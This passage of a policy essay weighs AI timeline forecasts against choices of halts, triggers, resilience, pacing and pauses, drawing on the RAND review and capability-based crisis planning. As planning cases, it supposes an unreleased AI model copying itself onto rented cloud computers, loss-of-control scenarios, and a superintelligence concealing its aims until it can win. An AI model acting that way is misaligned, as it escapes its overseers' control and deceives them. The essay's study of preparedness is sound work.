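Minimising regret also ignores how likely each future is. A government that instead minimised expected loss would prefer a halt to timely triggers only if the probability of early arrival were above 43%, assuming that superintelligence would otherwise arrive in the 2030s. If it would otherwise arrive after 2050, the threshold is 64%. With late triggers, these thresholds fall to 18% and 33%.

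Kokotajlo puts the probability of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50%, which would therefore justify a halt if triggers would come too late. Erdil puts it at 20%, which would justify a halt only if nearly all the remaining probability were in the 2030s. The two could still agree on a policy while disagreeing about the date, because the choice also depends on how well each expects triggers to work.

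### What RAND advises

The RAND review of AGI forecasting, published in April 2026, applies similar reasoning without calculating regrets. As an experiment, Sarma and colleagues had AI models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic draft most of it between October and December 2025, working from the lead researcher's outlines. The team checked the citations, some of which referred to papers that did not exist, and revised the drafts many times. They saw no sign that the models' errors favoured a particular conclusion, but could not rule out blind spots that all the models shared.

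The authors did not search the literature systematically, partly because most work on AGI forecasting appears on blogs, forums and prediction sites. Their review is therefore a guide to the debate and adds no independent evidence about when AGI will arrive.

The 2026 proposals advise governments to treat forecasts as military planners treat scenarios. Planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, because it is plausible and would have serious consequences. The proposals also call for forecasters to say how the outcome would change under different policies. A forecast of 20% doesn't help an official who needs to know whether a new law would lower the chance to 10%.

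The review ends its discussion of strategy with four principles. Governments should take the general shift towards earlier forecasts seriously and should not wait for experts to agree. They should prioritize investments that are useful on any timeline, such as technical staff, the ability to test AI systems, and forums for international coordination. They should match the timing of each policy to the right kind of evidence.

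Security rules, for example, should respond to what AI can do in the laboratory. A model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, even if nobody can buy it, so officials need access before release. Policies for workers can respond to job losses and wage changes as they happen. But systems for retraining and unemployment support take years to build, so governments have to build them in advance.

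The first principle is weaker than it looks because the forecasts are not independent. For security, Sarma and colleagues recommend planning for the shorter plausible timelines, since a government loses much less by building a testing programme too early than by missing a dangerous ability. This advice is stronger, but they admit that the argument can justify almost any amount of spending on safety if taken far enough, and that the harm from premature regulation, such as research that never gets done, is hard to see.

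Their advice on triggers is more cautious than the regret table might suggest. They think governments should reconsider their plans if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if it automates more than half of AI research. But they warn against making the response automatic. AI has already passed professional exams and reached other milestones that once seemed remarkable, without any dramatic change in policy. The right response also depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee.

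That flexibility takes time. In the earlier example, a government that spent its three months of warning reconsidering would be too late, even if it needed only two more months to act. Some leaders of AI companies expect human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, and the authors warn more broadly that on such timelines many of the recommended preparations "may not mature in time". They conclude that governments should immediately begin whatever they can finish quickly.

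### Planning for what a government must be able to do

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) offer a way to choose those preparations. They criticise governments for predicting the most likely threats and preparing for each one. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the country's preparations did not allow for people without symptoms spreading a disease, as many did with COVID-19. Britain's national security assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away or with less than a 1-in-100,000 chance of happening each year.

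The alternative is to ask what a government would need to do in many different crises. Suppose an unreleased AI model copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Even without knowing how likely this is, officials can ask who would notice, which agency would take charge, and whether that agency could legally shut the computers down.

The paper, published in August, does this in three steps. The researchers first collect scenarios in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. They wanted to avoid choosing only familiar stories and repeating the bias in an American set of 15 planning scenarios, 12 of which concerned terrorism. They therefore describe each class with three yes-or-no features, which give eight combinations. For loss of control, the features are whether access to the AI is concentrated, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI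 has improved itself.

They then list 65 government capabilities, each combining an action with a target, such as cutting off access to a deployed AI system. For each scenario, raters judge whether the capability would apply, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They also rate its effectiveness and harmful side effects on three-point scales.

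Finally, a government chooses a rule for ranking the capabilities. A "no-regret" rule counts the scenarios in which a capability helps without severe side effects. Another rule counts only capabilities that would change the course of a crisis, and a third counts only those that have no substitute in the worst scenarios.

In a pilot, the team rated 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. The main exception was the rule that counts only decisive measures, under which mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for cutting off deployed AI systems. If the general pattern holds, governments could start on coordination before deciding how cautious to be.

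The pilot also gives a reason not to rely on improvisation. In 62% of the capability-scenario pairs for loss of control, the raters judged that a government would need the capability but could not improvise it in time. The figure for cyberattacks was 36%, because existing institutions could do more of the work. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once. If each of the 12 had an independent 95% chance of working, the chance of all of them working would be 0.95¹², or about 54%.

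These results are illustrative, since the researchers did the rating themselves and often had no real cases to judge from. A more basic limit is that every scenario in the collection is a crisis, so the rankings can help a government decide what to buy first but not how much to spend in total. A capability can pass the "no-regret" test and still be a waste if no crisis comes. The researchers also leave open when a government should invest in measures that only some futures require.

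Some preparations, however, require few resources. The paper recommends naming a lead agency for each kind of crisis and checking which contacts officials could call on at AI companies and allied governments. A government could do both within weeks, so they suit even the shortest timelines. During the 2008 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and COVID-19, governments built such networks of contacts only after the emergency had begun.

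### Resilience and the need for survivable failures

The proposals for governments differ most in how much warning they require. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer measures that help across a wide range of risk estimates. Many of these build resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it. Bengio and colleagues list stronger critical infrastructure, tools that detect AI-generated content, and institutions that can respond to new threats. A more secure power grid is useful whether superintelligence arrives in 2028, in 2060 or never.

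Governments can build resilience without predicting a date or recognising a threshold, but it takes years and helps only if society survives the first serious failures. Relying on resilience therefore means assuming that AI will cause smaller disasters before it can cause an irreversible one, so that each incident gives some warning of the next. That assumption is reasonable for cyberattacks, which are already common, but much less so for a superintelligence that conceals its aims until it can win. Someone who doubts the assumption can still support all the resilience measures but will not consider them sufficient.

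### How early a trigger must come

Triggered restrictions work only if the warning comes early enough for people to notice the danger, decide what to do and enforce the decision. METR's study of Anthropic took about two and a half months. If a government then needed three months to decide and three more to enforce a restriction, the whole process would take eight and a half months. If the relevant ability doubled every four months, it would grow by a factor of 2^(8.5/4), or about 4.4, so the trigger would have to come when AI was at less than a quarter of the dangerous level. If the doubling time fell to two months, the factor would be about 19.

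Many people will think a trigger that early is excessive, and they may not cooperate. Mengesha describes experiments in which groups had to contribute money to avoid a climate catastrophe. When players did not know where the threshold for catastrophe was, cooperation collapsed, even among those who wanted it to succeed, because each expected less of the others. Mengesha proposes a public registry where companies and agencies would file plans in advance, stating what would make them act and what they would do. This would address their doubts about one another, but they still would not know where the threshold is.

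Anthropic's chief executive now supports restrictions of this kind. In September, he called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). In a sequel on 30 November, he proposed letting governments block dangerous models, including ones that companies use only internally. He also proposed making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.

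In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates how much such waiting periods would delay AI progress. If the rule began in January 2027 and covered every improvement, the median delay to the full automation of AI research would be about two months. AI that could do nearly all white-collar work would come three and a half to five months later. Amodei has promised to try a 14-day period at Anthropic, which would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if the company continued it. The estimates are very uncertain, but they are forecasts of a policy's effects, which Sarma and colleagues ask for.

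In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies use no more than 15% of their computing power to make AI more capable. They roughly estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

In the earlier example, the original plan failed in five of the 12 futures. Adding two months to every warning, about the delay Lifland expects from the longer waiting period, reduces the failures only to four. Adding a year reduces them to one. Larsen and Dean still think a year would probably be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that year to put a more lasting policy in place.

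Governments can also prepare the means to slow AI development before deciding whether to use them. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and legal tools a slowdown would need. People who expect superintelligence in 2050 can support this too, since it preserves the option to slow down without requiring anyone to use it. But Leicht warns that nobody has settled what "pacing" means in practice, so governments may hurriedly adopt a badly designed version.

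### Pausing before the warning

The AI Futures Project wants governments to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. Its members expect AI to make human researchers obsolete in 2027 unless someone slows development, so they cannot count on another warning. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement. An American pause would allow time for negotiations and show China that the United States was serious. If the talks failed and the Chinese government was determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without falling behind.

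The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes the agreement the group hopes for. In this scenario, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Unlike *AI 2027*, which was a forecast, *AI 2040* is a recommendation.

A pause requires much less preparation than most restrictions. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, think the American government could order one today with almost no setup, for example by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers. They see this as a stopgap until officials can introduce more precise rules. Those rules might allow companies to automate AI research only with models at least nine months old, or require independent assessors to enforce a limit on risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. That limit would still allow a company to create a risk of about 11%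 over a year (1 − 0.99¹²). Enforcing it would also require the kind of probability estimate that Narayanan and Kapoor consider too unreliable for policy.

A supporter of triggers could reply that governments should wait for a clearer sign, since a pause is so quick to order. This is a good argument if politicians would act as fast as the law allowed and researchers could see the sign in time. It does not apply to an agreement with China, which would take much longer to negotiate and verify than an order to American companies would take to issue.

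Supporters of an immediate pause must assume that rivals won't use the time to overtake. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States can slow down without being overtaken because it has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. That advantage could shrink if China pooled its chips or American export controls failed. Amodei considers a pause infeasible. He also considers it undesirable because of AI's benefits and the danger that authoritarian states would build it first.

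They must also assume that people will learn something during the pause. Lifland wants to prevent dangerous systems until researchers know "with high confidence" how to build them safely, and expects this to take longer than a year or two. Amodei believes AI can be built safely and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. If researchers never reached high confidence, a pause that both countries kept could last for decades, and the loss from a halt could be far higher than the 40 in the regret table.
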